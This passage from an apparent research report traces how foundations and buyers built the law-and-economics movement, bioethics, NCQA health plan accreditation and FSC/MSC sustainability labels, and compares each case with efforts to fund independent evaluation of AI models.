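The admissions rule is a good answer to the fear that a company could choose which judges to influence, but it does not show whether the teaching was slanted. George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that Manne gave liberal economists uncontroversial topics, and he remarked, "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Butler himself said that Samuelson usually talked about personal investment.

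The measured effects on regulation and sentencing suggest that the course did change results, although Butler also used to tell judges that if they were doing their job properly, "there really should not be many different results in your cases". The centre's own annual report for 1982 quoted an appeals judge who felt the course had made him better able to decide an issue in half of his recent cases. The evidence on antitrust, which Manne had stressed to corporations, is too thin to show whether contributors got what they wanted.

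Ash and colleagues think the instructors' academic standards made the course more persuasive, since judges would have seen through crude advocacy. If so, a sponsor can gain influence by choosing which honest experts an audience hears, without dictating their conclusions.

The case is also unusual because the ideas suited people with money. Muehlhauser makes this point about the wider free-market movement and doubts that its methods would work as well for ideas without rich beneficiaries. AI evaluation suits people with money less well, because its findings can delay a product or embarrass the company that made it.

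### A planned closure

John Olin told his foundation to shut down within the lifetimes of its trustees. He feared that liberals would otherwise take it over, as he believed they had taken over the Ford Foundation. Spending all of a foundation's assets by a chosen date is called "spending down", and the trustees had more than twenty years to prepare for it. Olin died in 1982, and the foundation received more money from a family trust in 1993. Mayer puts the total assets it had to spend at about $370 million.

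They used some of that time to make large final gifts. Harvard Law School (2003) announced a last grant of $10 million, the largest foundation grant in its history, and called it the "capstone" of an 18-year relationship. Stanford received a last grant of $3 million, which brought its total to $8.2 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. By then Stanford's programme had made 369 research grants to faculty and students.

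Both programmes still exist. Harvard's John M. Olin Center for Law, Economics, and Business still describes itself as supported by an Olin grant. Stanford Law School's *Availability of Research Grants and Fellowship Support* (2026) offers students up to $8,000 for the 2025–26 academic year. The universities already had professors, students and lecture rooms before Olin funded them, so its last gifts could go towards fellowships and seminars. A free-standing organisation that loses its main donor also has to find money for staff salaries.

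New donors also appeared. Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008) reported that another foundation was investing an initial $10 million, including $2.8 million for research on law and economic growth at eight leading law schools. At George Mason, a programme named after Manne has run workshops for more than 2,000 participants from 429 academic institutions since 2010, according to the Law & Economics Center's *Henry G. Manne Program in Law & Economics Studies*. The original judges' course ended in 1998, but the centre has continued to teach judges in other formats.

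## Bioethics gained authority while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did not

Henry Manne was a law professor when he set out to change how law schools taught, but the founders of some other fields were outsiders who claimed questions that an established profession regarded as its own. In the 1960s and 1970s, theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to work full-time on moral problems in medicine, which doctors had previously handled themselves. They called themselves bioethicists, and within about twenty years most American hospitals and medical schools had incorporated bioethics.

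Cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them later, needed recognition from cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who hoped to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, needed recognition from chemists. Both groups had donors and devoted members, but neither won scientific acceptance.

### New medical powers and reluctant doctors

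In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, developed a permanent shunt that let patients with failed kidneys use a dialysis machine repeatedly. His centre had 17 places and far more candidates. Doctors could tell who needed dialysis, but medical knowledge could not settle which of those patients should get a place. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) recounts that Scribner gave the choice to a committee of lay people and one surgeon, who considered each candidate's income, occupation, marital status and future potential. After a front-page article in The New York Times, critics called it the "God Committee".

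Scandals in medical research raised different questions. In 1966 Henry Beecher exposed abuses in experiments on people. Six years later The New York Times revealed that the US Public Health Service had deceived Black men with syphilis into joining a study and left them untreated for decades.

Many leading doctors wanted no outside help. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission on medicine and ethics. Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who had just performed the first successful human heart transplant, told Mondale he was "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts". Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help, and said that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Mondale kept reintroducing his proposal, and in 1974 the government set up a national commission on research with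 human subjects.

European doctors had the same machines, so new technology alone can't explain why bioethics began in America. The historian Robert Baker, whose 2013 account Muehlhauser found especially compelling, points to the American Medical Association (AMA). From 1903 until the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles by his own moral sense. When judges and officials needed an authoritative position, the AMA had none to offer, so they turned to outsiders. Baker calls this a "vacuum of moral authority". In the Netherlands, by contrast, the doctors' association negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and Britain's National Health Service quietly restricted dialysis to younger patients, both without major involvement from bioethicists.

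Baker's comparison is persuasive, though it rests on only a few countries. Historians broadly agree on what happened, when and how, but still dispute why (Schütz 2023, *Strategic Ambiguity*). If Baker is right, AI evaluators have a harder start than bioethicists did, because frontier developers test their own models and write their own safety policies. In that respect they look more like the European medical associations than the AMA.

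### The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute

Private grants paid the salaries of many early bioethicists before anyone was required to consult them. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969. Its early money came from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities (a federal agency) and an individual donor, Elizabeth Dollard. Callahan had expected a staff of four or five at most, but by the end of the 1970s the centre had 15 people and a budget of nearly $1 million a year. It published the field's leading journal, and its summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics.

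Rockefeller advised the founders to stay out of universities. According to *Bioethics Centers*, they also stayed independent because they feared that academic ties would narrow the centre's mix of disciplines. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, by contrast, opened at Georgetown University in July 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation, and set up professorships and a degree programme. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Dozens of other centres followed over the next thirty years, almost all inside universities. Graduate programmes in bioethics appeared in the 1980s, and the Institute of Medicine, in *Society's Choices* (1995), counted about a dozen.

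Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics, but that they "got lucky" in how far the effects went. The grants paid for the usual fellowships, workshops, libraries and professorships. The funders had no control over the AMA's long silence and could not have known how soon judges and officials would want advice.

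### Judges, officials and accreditors ask for advice

The new national commission hired Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, to write its statement of principles for research on people. He joined its staff in December 1976 and wrote what became the Belmont Report. He was already writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress, who also worked at the institute, and each text influenced the other. The textbook analysed moral problems under four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Publishers had seen no market for ethics textbooks because medical schools had not required ethics courses. When the schools began to require them, Beauchamp and Childress had a textbook ready.

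Ethicists came into hospitals largely through the courts. In 1975 Karen Quinlan fell into a persistent vegetative state after a drug overdose. Her parents asked her doctors to remove her respirator, but they refused because they considered it euthanasia. The New Jersey Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1976 and said that such decisions should involve an "ethics committee". Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, explains that the judges took the idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel, and wrongly assumed that hospitals commonly had such committees. They mainly had in mind a committee that would assess a patient's chance of recovery. In 1977 the Hastings Center held a conference on what the committees should do.

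Few hospitals formed ethics committees until the federal government threatened to supervise them. In 1983 it issued the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination against the handicapped. The American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics argued that local ethics review would be more valuable than federal oversight, and the American Medical Association (AMA) joined them in a lawsuit. The AMA had previously opposed the idea of ethics committees, according to Baker, but in 1984 it called on hospitals to form them voluntarily. This change suggests that a profession may accept outside advisers when the likely alternative is government supervision.

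Committees then spread quickly. A society within the American Hospital Association found them in 26 percent of responding hospitals in 1983 and 60 percent in 1985. The best-known figures, reported by Baker, show a steeper rise, from 4.3 to 60 percent over the same period, but the 4.3 percent comes from a different survey, of more than 400 hospitals that all had over 200 beds. Aulisio puts the share at over 90 percent by the late 1990s.

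Legal requirements seem to have mattered a great deal. Maryland made ethics committees compulsory in 1987. Two years later, 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals in a survey had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia, where many administrators saw no need for them. Congress dropped a national requirement from a 1990 bill on patients' rights because the committees were new and nobody knew how well they worked. But from January 1992, the private body that accredits hospitals required each one to have a committee or some similar process. A hospital that did not comply risked its payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

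A rule can create demand for advisers without ensuring that anyone takes their advice. Heitman doubted that hospitals that set up an ethics committee only to satisfy the accreditor would soon have an active one. Even on established committees, members could be unsure of their purpose, and most patients did not know the committee existed.

The figures for medical schools need correcting too. None of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. Baker writes that 84 percent did by 1984, but that number appears to come from a 1985 study, described in *Bioethics Education*, which counted schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. In 1989 only 43 of 127 schools had a separate required course in ethics, although Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues (2009), in *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics*, add that 100 covered it within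 other courses. They also note that the schools' accrediting body began to require teaching on ethical subjects in 1985. *Ethics education in US allopathic medical schools*, a later national survey, suggests that many more schools now require an ethics course. Of the 61 schools that responded, 54 had one, but only 39 percent of schools replied, and those that care about ethics may have been more likely to answer.

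### Who paid for bioethics later

Callahan recalled that after the 1980s, none of the large national foundations that had supported his Hastings Center regularly made bioethics grants to anyone. Between 1995 and 1998, only about 5 percent of the 1,000 largest American foundations made any bioethics grants. One foundation official suspected that other foundations feared publicity over subjects such as assisted suicide. By then, most bioethicists could find jobs at universities, and accreditation rules gave hospitals and medical schools a continuing reason to consult them. The Institute on Human Values in Medicine, which had promoted ethics teaching with federal money since 1971, had fewer alternatives and closed after losing that money.

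Callahan had wanted bioethicists to ask what the new biology meant for society, and he came to regret that most of them worked on narrower clinical questions such as informed consent. He thought this was partly because it was harder to raise money for the larger questions. Schütz traces some of the narrowing to Callahan's own 1973 programme, in which he urged bioethicists to start from the problems that doctors and scientists believed they faced.

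Companies have also come to fund bioethics. In a 2008 history, the sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey mention drug makers, medical device makers and genetic engineering firms in particular. They knew of no data showing how the field's funding sources had changed over time.

A bioethicist who takes a company's money may hesitate to condemn its products, and the company can use her name to reassure the public. Defenders of such work can argue that companies make many ethical decisions before a product reaches a patient, when advice can still change it, and that readers can allow for a payment if the adviser discloses it. But disclosure does little good if the advice stays inside the company. The field seems to have neglected the industry, though money may not be the reason. *Bioethics Education* observes that medical school courses give little time to the ethical problems posed by drug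 companies, and links this to the courses' focus on individual patient care.

### Cryonicists and cryobiologists

Cryonics began in the 1960s, and fifty years later its practitioners had frozen only about 250 people. Muehlhauser thinks the early advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology made similar mistakes. Both groups wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and they got a great deal of press coverage. The coverage irritated established scientists, who thought their own work deserved it more. Some also supposed, wrongly, that it had brought in large sums. The advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about neighbouring sciences, where they might otherwise have found recruits and research money.

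The Society for Cryobiology took formal action against cryonics in 1982. Its governors argued over the subject for several hours at one meeting, according to the cryonicists' magazine, *Cryonics* (1982). The members then voted on new bylaws and a policy statement, and *Cryonics* (1983) reported that the vote "went heavily against us". The new bylaw, reproduced in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), allowed two-thirds of the governors to deny membership to or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

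Muehlhauser also passes on more serious allegations, most of them from the cryonicist Mike Darwin's essay *Cold War* (1991). On this account, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. The cryobiologists also allegedly urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. The bylaw is documented, but the other charges need more caution because Darwin was a party to the quarrel. Donors kept cryonics going, though it never attracted much research money or became part of normal medicine.

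### Drexler and the chemists

Eric Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology in a 1986 book. He described "assemblers", molecular machines that would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern and could build more assemblers. The idea helped inspire a large public programme, but the programme funded other people.

On December 1, 2003, Chemical and Engineering News published an exchange of letters in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, said that molecular assembly was impossible and accused Drexler of frightening people with the prospect of self-copying machines that would consume everything in their path. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law allocating $3.7 billion to nanotechnology research. The writer Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reported that none of the money was earmarked for molecular manufacturing. Most of it went to projects that used variations on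 conventional chemistry to develop new materials.

Smalley's letters came two days before the bill was signed, too late to have shaped it. But some scientists had dismissed Drexler long before, and their opinion may have reached the people who drafted the bill.

### Hostility or weak claims?

The history of bioethics supports Muehlhauser's caution about blaming hostility for the slow growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Bioethicists faced hostile experts too. The historian David Rothman found that most physicians who went on record were deeply troubled by losing authority to outsiders. Bioethics grew despite their opposition because judges, officials and accreditors had power over hospitals and wanted advice. Cryonicists had no such ally against the cryobiologists, and Congress could have helped Drexler but funded chemistry and materials science instead.

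Bioethicists could also be useful immediately. A family and a doctor who disagreed about a respirator needed help quickly, and an ethicist could offer it without first proving a scientific theory. Cryonics, by contrast, depends on medicine that does not yet exist. Inside Science reports that when cryonicists examined the body of an early patient named Bedford in 1991, they were relieved to find no discolouration and that the ice cubes around him still had sharp corners. This was good evidence that he had stayed frozen, but it did not show whether anyone could revive him.

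AI evaluators, even those who have come under political attack, are closer to the bioethicists in this respect. An evaluator who gets past a model's safeguards can show the developer how, and the developer can repeat the test. Evaluators who warn about dangers from future models have a harder task, since they can't yet demonstrate the harm.

Weak technical claims therefore seem to be a larger cause of failure in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology than hostility from neighbouring fields, but that hostility may have kept the claims weak for longer. A young cryobiologist who risked expulsion for working on cryonics had good reason to choose another subject, and research that might have strengthened or refuted the claims was not done. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with a field that had equally doubtful claims but was on good terms with neighbouring fields.

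## Rating American health plans: the National Committee for Quality Assurance

The Joint Commission, the private body that accredits American hospitals, had less success accrediting health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are insurers that cover care from a limited network of doctors for a fixed premium. It closed its HMO programme in 1990, only a few years after starting it. In a 1996 article in the magazine *Managed Care*, Mullen quotes a consultant to the commission who said few HMOs saw the benefit of a rigorous review "when there was no governmental or payment incentive to do so".

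In the same year a small rival, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), set out to review the same companies. It now collects results from health plans that cover 236 million people. Unlike the Joint Commission's programme, NCQA had the support of some of the country's largest buyers of health insurance from the start.

### A trade body becomes independent

Two trade associations of health plans created NCQA in 1979. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, they thought standardised data would help plans provide good care. But Bodenheimer (1999), in *The Movement for Improved Quality in Health Care*, says they hoped to fend off federal monitoring.

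Accounts of NCQA's change in 1990 differ in a similar way. In an anniversary history, NCQA (2015) credits employers and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy. Two years before the change, the foundation had paid for meetings to find out whether businesses and health plans wanted an independent reviewer. They did, so it gave NCQA a grant to begin work in April 1990, and employers, mainly Fortune 500 companies, matched the money. According to Bodenheimer, a group of HMOs allied with large employers restructured NCQA's board to reduce competition from newer HMOs that they presumed were worse.

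Both accounts may be true. The foundation had checked that buyers wanted the work before paying anyone to do it. The established HMOs also had a commercial motive, and critics soon complained that accreditation favoured them. By 1996 plans paid at least $30,000 for a review, and Oncology NEWS International's *NCQA Is Setting Standards for Managed Care Plans* reports fears that the expense would drive small regional plans out of business. Large AI developers could have the same reason to support audits that smaller rivals can't afford.

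### Inspections and measurements

NCQA accredits health plans and publishes measurements of their performance. It has compared accreditation to a car's safety inspection and the measurements to a road test.

When a health plan sought accreditation in the 1990s, a team of doctors and managed-care experts read its documents and medical records, interviewed its staff and spent two to four days observing it. The team compared its findings with about 50 standards. Quality improvement counted for 40 percent of the score, and checks on doctors' training and malpractice history for another 20 percent. A national committee of physicians then granted accreditation for three years or one year, granted it provisionally, or refused it.

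The measurements are called HEDIS, originally short for Health Plan Employer Data and Information Set and now for Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set. NCQA took over their management in 1992. One of the older measures is the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye examination, since diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices. In simplified form:

score = members with diabetes who had the examination ÷ all eligible members with diabetes

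Suppose a plan has 10,000 diabetic members and 6,000 of them had the examination, for a score of 60 percent. If the plan's records identify only 8,000 of the diabetics, mostly people who see a doctor often, and 5,600 of those had the examination, its poor records would raise its reported score to 70 percent.

This was a real difficulty when NCQA began. Margaret O'Kane, its president since 1990, recalls that company benefits managers would ask a health plan about its diabetes care and be told it was excellent. When they asked how many diabetic members the plan had, it didn't know. An auditor therefore has to check how a plan found its diabetic members as well as how it counted their examinations. NCQA-certified auditors review the plan's data systems, compare its calculations with the written specification and check a sample of medical records.

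The overall rating combines nearly 50 measures of clinical care and patient experience. NCQA (2025) calculates it as a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 5, adds bonus points if the plan is accredited, and rounds to the nearest half star.

A plan could score well on eye examinations, which are a process measure, while many of its members still lost their sight. Critics pressed NCQA in the 1990s to measure outcomes instead, and in 1995 a group that included large purchasers set up a separate foundation to do so. Cary Sennett, who ran performance measurement at NCQA, answered that the science of measuring outcomes was immature. Few patients in any one plan have a given disease, some plans have sicker members than others, and an outcome may take so long to appear that nobody can say which plan was responsible. Bodenheimer adds that publishing scores improves only the care they cover, so overall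 care could get worse while HEDIS scores rose.

### Buyers who could refuse

Companies such as Xerox, IBM and General Motors chose which health plans to offer their workers, and by 1998 thirty large corporations would contract only with plans that NCQA had accredited. Bodenheimer observes that the employers who cared about quality tended to be those that foreign competition had forced to improve their own products.

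They also hoped to save money. The telephone company GTE found that hospital costs in its high-performance plans were 11.5 percent below the national average in 1995, according to a page by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health-care quality. GTE's comparison does not show that better care caused the saving. Most HEDIS measures at the time covered care that patients needed but did not get, and providing that care raises costs.

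Most employers never required accreditation, and some unaccredited plans thrived. In a survey of 1,500 employers, only 11 percent relied on quality data when choosing plans. The minority that did require accreditation still had a large effect because they bought insurance for so many people. By December 1997 NCQA had reviewed 285 of 630 plans, fewer than half, but those plans covered more than 75 percent of all HMO members.

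NCQA was willing to refuse accreditation to plans that paid for its reviews, and by April 1996 it had refused 14 percent of those it had evaluated. By October 1998, however, 96 percent of reviewed plans had accreditation of some kind. Plans may have improved or learned what the reviewers wanted, but NCQA may also have become more lenient.

Employers also helped extend the reviews beyond HMOs. In 2007 NCQA began to evaluate preferred provider organisations under the same standards as HMOs. These plans give patients a wider choice of doctors, and at the time they covered nearly two-thirds of privately insured Americans. Quality Digest's *Employers, Unions, Consumer Advocates Endorse New NCQA Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (2007) reports that 41 employers, unions and other groups supported the change.

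Government programmes added to the demand. From 1997 Medicare required its managed-care plans to submit HEDIS data. Federal health law later required plans sold on the public insurance exchanges to have accreditation from NCQA or another approved body, and some states required it for Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. KFF Health News' *Health Plan Watchdog Still Seeks Progress After 25 Years* reports that O'Kane, when asked whether plans were receptive to evaluation, replied that it was "less than voluntary".

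Medicare also ties money to the results. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026) that these ratings will affect the bonuses plans receive in 2028. The government produces the ratings itself but draws on HEDIS. RISE (2026), which runs conferences for the health insurance industry, reports that HEDIS measures are to make up half of the ratings' weight.

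### Living on fees

In the late 1990s NCQA got 40 percent of its budget from accreditation fees. The rest came from foundation grants, contracts, education and publications. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Committee For Quality Assurance* show that it later relied less on grants.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions and grants | Fees for programme services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $41.6 million | 3.9% | 91.1% |
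| 2014 | $60.0 million | 1.3% | 94.2% |
| 2018 | $71.8 million | 5.6% | 88.7% |
| 2021 | $98.6 million | 35.8% | 59.3% |
| 2024 | $103.1 million | 24.8% | 68.6% |

By 2014 NCQA could easily have survived without donors, although relying on fees from the organisations it judges could make it less rigorous. Contributions have since become important again, but they can include government grants, so the increase does not necessarily mean that NCQA depends on foundations again. Fee income also grew, from $37.9 million in 2011 to $70.7 million in 2024. NCQA spent $8.8 million more than it received in 2024, but it had net assets of $124 million.

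### Plans that stopped publishing

A plan could submit its HEDIS results to NCQA without letting the public see them. In a 2002 JAMA paper, McCormick and colleagues studied which plans did this. They followed HMOs through NCQA's databases for 1997, 1998 and 1999, divided them into thirds by score, and counted how many in the highest and lowest thirds stopped making their results public a year later. They adjusted for the type of plan and its method of collecting data.

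Of the 329 HMOs that published scores in 1997, 161 (49 percent) withdrew in 1998. Of the 292 that published in 1998, including 130 newcomers, 67 (23 percent) withdrew in 1999. In 1998, the odds of withdrawing (the number of plans that withdrew divided by the number that stayed) were 3.6 times as high in the lowest-scoring third as in the highest (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 7.0). In 1999, they were 5.7 times as high (interval 2.7 to 17.7).

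These withdrawals distort the published average. If three plans score 50, 60 and 70 percent and the worst stops publishing, the average rises from 60 to 65 percent although no patient gets better care. KFF Health News' *HMOs with Low Ratings More Likely Than Higher-Rated HMOs To Keep Scores* quotes David Himmelstein, who co-wrote the study, as concluding that the true quality of HMO care was "currently unknowable". He and his colleagues wanted the government to make disclosure compulsory.

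The study can't prove that low scores caused the withdrawals. A plan in financial trouble might have given poor care and also stopped publishing for reasons unrelated to its scores. But NCQA had said plans that kept their results private scored significantly lower, and the published average misleads readers whatever the plans' motives.

Plans can still opt out of public reporting. NCQA rated 998 plans in 2025, all of which had chosen to report. If a plan with fewer than 15,000 members opts out, the public list omits it, according to NCQA's *Resources for Health Plans*.

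The industry does not always welcome the published results. *More health plans score 5 stars on NCQA ratings, but for-profits underperform* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that 18 plans received five stars in September 2026, up from 11 a year earlier, and that all 18 were nonprofits. The average rating rose from 3.483 to 3.493, a change small enough to come from differences in which plans chose to publish.

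Patients make only limited use of the scores. In the late 1990s, 47 percent of employees at large companies and 80 percent at small ones had no choice of health plan. When Medicare later gave its members report cards, satisfaction ratings affected which plans they joined, but the other measures did not. NCQA's early influence therefore came mostly from organisations that bought insurance for many people.

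### Who could ask for AI evaluations

The business customers of AI developers most resemble the employers. A bank or hospital group could refuse to buy access to a model unless an outside evaluator had tested it and published the results. Without the requirement to publish, a developer could commission a test and keep a bad result to itself, as the HMOs did.

However, AI developers' customers have less bargaining power than the employers had. There were about 650 HMOs in 1998, so an employer that rejected one could usually find another. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a customer that rejects one company may have to accept a weaker product. A developer would find it harder to turn away a group of large customers that agreed on the same condition.

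Customers would also pay mainly for tests that protect them. A bank wants to know whether a model gives wrong answers or leaks account details. It has much less reason to test whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

NCQA formed a working group on AI with health plans and providers in August 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA)*, and now runs a "learning collaborative" in which organisations compare how they use the technology. This could help them agree on what to require from suppliers. But sharing experience falls well short of refusing to buy an untested model, and these organisations are concerned with AI in health care, not the wider dangers of frontier models.

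Some harms that customers can ignore cost insurers money. A company that insures a developer against lawsuits must pay if the developer's model injures outsiders and a court holds the developer liable. The insurer could charge less after a good audit or refuse cover without one. But to set a price, it needs to estimate how often such losses occur, and there is little past data on the rarest and worst. An insurer may find it easier to exclude those losses from the policy, and would then have no reason to ask for an audit.

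Governments that buy AI could do the most, because they can act for people who never use the product. A purchasing agency could make evaluation and publication terms of a contract, without waiting for a law requiring audits of every developer, and it could pay more for good results, as Medicare does. The terms would bind only developers that wanted the contract, and officials who urgently needed a model might waive them. Medicare was slow to use its powers over health plans. By early 1999 it had the authority to publish HEDIS results for every Medicare HMO, even without the plan's consent, but had not yet done so.

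## Sustainable fish and timber labels: from grants to fees

A shopper can't tell by looking at a plank or a fish finger whether it came from a well-managed forest or fishery. Certification schemes send inspectors to the source and let sellers put a logo on products that pass. In the 1990s, American foundations helped build two of the best-known schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC).

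Like NCQA, the MSC began with grants and is now funded by fees. Health plans paid NCQA for a review whether they passed or failed, but the MSC earns its money from sales of products that carry its logo, so it earns nothing from a fishery that fails.

### How foundations built a timber label

In the 1980s environmental groups urged people to boycott tropical timber. A boycott hurts careful foresters as well as careless ones, and certification offered a way to tell them apart. The MacArthur Foundation's list of grants, *Forest Stewardship Council*, includes $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international body that would monitor certifiers. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) followed in 1993, and MacArthur later gave it $350,000 for strategic planning and $425,000 to expand certification worldwide. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund also paid the FSC to accredit certifiers and develop regional standards.

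The sociologist Tim Bartley studied these grants in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), and *How Foundations’ Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement Change the International Population* (Elkind, 2015) sets out his argument. Earlier scholars had held that foundations tame protest movements mainly by funding their moderate wing. Bartley agreed that the funders preferred moderates, but argued that they had also created an arena where groups with different aims met regularly and worked on a shared project. Because the foundations had different interests and coordinated their grants, they drew in a wide range of organisations. Other organisations with no direct connection to the funders then joined.

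Some of the money went to groups that used disruptive tactics. Bartley called this a "good cop/bad cop strategy", in which protesters pressured companies and moderate grantees offered certification as the way to relieve that pressure. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry*, the fund supported the Western Ancient Forest Campaign and the Wilderness Society's media work to educate grassroots campaigners who might otherwise have been hostile to the label. It also paid the Natural Resources Defense Council, which formed a working group of large conservation organisations to explain sustainable forestry to their members. Activists could keep confronting companies, but they now shared a demand that companies buy certified wood.

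Elkind criticises Bartley for counting only grants made explicitly for certification. The same foundation programmes made other grants that may have helped, and their officers may have introduced people to each other or lobbied for a movement. Bartley also did not systematically examine what each grant paid for. His study is therefore better at showing how the foundations organised the field than at measuring how much they contributed. His earlier paper, *Certifying Forests and Factories* (2003), names activists' campaigns against companies as one of two causes of private certification, so the foundations do not deserve all the credit.

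The Ford Foundation's *Managing a Funder Collaborative* gives a participant's account of the coordination. Fran Korten, a Ford grantmaker, had supported community forestry in Indonesia and the Philippines and wanted to bring certification to the United States. At an early meeting, an officer of the Pew Charitable Trusts asked the groups present whether they meant to serve a few committed consumers or to change how most American timber was cut. They chose the broader goal, and Korten concluded that Ford would need partners.

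The group grew to 35 or 40 organisations and met twice a year. Grantees and companies attended most of each three-day meeting. Afterwards the funders met in private, went through 10 to 20 pressing problems and discussed what each foundation could pay for. They funded new organisations and helped choose their leaders. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund estimated that foundations had started or financed "ten, maybe fifteen institutions". Companies had been reluctant to endorse a project that might vanish within a year, and a group of funders reassured them more than a single foundation could. Korten also saw a danger that grantees would take a suggestion from all their funders at once as an order.

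### Home Depot asks and the timber companies refuse

The foundations knew that certified wood needed buyers. In 1997 the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the MacArthur Foundation supported a buyers' group for North America, following a British consortium of companies backed by the conservation organisation WWF. The MacArthur Foundation's *Certified Forest Products Council* lists $180,000 that year to link well-managed forests to markets. Two years later the foundation gave $555,000 for general operations and $31,000 to arrange celebrity announcements promoting the FSC.

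Large retailers responded, partly because protesters had targeted them. Environmental groups campaigned inside Home Depot's shops, and the company asked its suppliers for FSC certification. The seven leading industrial forest companies in the United States refused, even though Home Depot was their largest single customer. The Conservation and Community Investment Forum's *Analysis of the Status of Current Certification Schemes In Promoting Conservation* (2002), which seven foundations paid for, explains that they could refuse because Home Depot had no other source with the same range of products, prices and reliability. Most of the timber companies had not earned their cost of capital in the previous ten years, and their managers feared that the FSC's rules would put them out of business. In some regions the FSC also relied on local environmental groups to coordinate certification, and those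 groups had fought the same companies for years.

Smaller producers did certify their land, but they couldn't supply the volume and variety that big retailers wanted. Mills found it easier to sell certified boards as ordinary ones, and the Forum estimated that more than 80 percent of certified lumber lost its label before reaching the consumer.

Unlike the employers who insisted on accredited health plans, Home Depot could not take its business elsewhere, and a bank that asked a frontier developer for an audit might not be able to either.

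The American timber industry's trade association launched its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in 1995. Critics objected that a company applying for this label could help decide where the audit took place, who carried it out and what the report contained. The Forum thought the FSC had still done some good among companies that rejected it, because its high standard pressed them to develop a credible alternative. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund says that the FSC now certifies a quarter of the world's working forests and that other systems certify another quarter.

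Certification has been weakest in the tropics, the region the boycotts had targeted. The Forum saw little point in using the FSC to save Indonesia's rainforest, because no logging operation there could meet the standard and clear-cutting was too profitable. Bartley (2017), in *Transnational Private Regulation in Practice*, later used fieldwork to examine the limits of certification in Indonesia.

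### How a fishery gets the blue label

WWF and Unilever founded the MSC in 1996. WWF feared the effects of overfishing, and Unilever, which bought about a fifth of the whitefish sold worldwide, needed a continuing supply. Unilever announced that all its fish would come from certified suppliers by 2005, so the MSC started with a large committed buyer, whereas the FSC had to recruit such buyers. But some environmental groups distrusted the MSC label because a multinational had helped found it.

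The MSC divides the work between several bodies:

- **The standard.** The MSC writes it. Its trustees take advice from a technical board of scientists and from a stakeholder council that includes the seafood industry, conservation groups and academics.
- **The assessment.** An independent certifier sends a team of experts to judge the fishery against the standard. Other scientists review the team's judgement, and the report is public.
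- **The certifiers.** A separate company, Assurance Services International, oversees them.
- **The supply chain.** Every company that handles the fish on its way to the shop needs its own certificate, so that nobody can mix in uncertified fish.

A fishery pays its certifier directly. In 2002 the Forum put the cost at $20,000 to $100,000 or more, depending on the fishery's size. A certificate lasts five years, with a review each year.

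The MSC gets none of that money. It charges the companies that put its logo on their products an annual fee and a royalty of 0.5 percent of the wholesale value:

royalty = 0.005 × wholesale value of labelled fish

A company that sells £40 million of labelled fish a year at wholesale prices would owe the MSC £200,000 in annual royalties. On a tin that costs a supermarket £1, the royalty is half a penny. If all the company's fish came from one fishery, the MSC would receive £1 million over the life of that fishery's certificate. The MSC would lose £200,000 a year if the fishery lost its certificate and the company could not find certified fish elsewhere.

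### From grants to royalties

The founders always intended the MSC to support itself by licensing its logo, but by 2002 it had certified only six fisheries and had little to license. It came close to bankruptcy. According to the trade publication IntraFish, some of the MSC's main funders warned in 2004 of a crisis of credibility. The MSC then laid off staff, and a new chief executive, Rupert Howes, looked for other sources of income. In 2006 foundations still provided about 75 percent of the MSC's income and fees about 7 percent.

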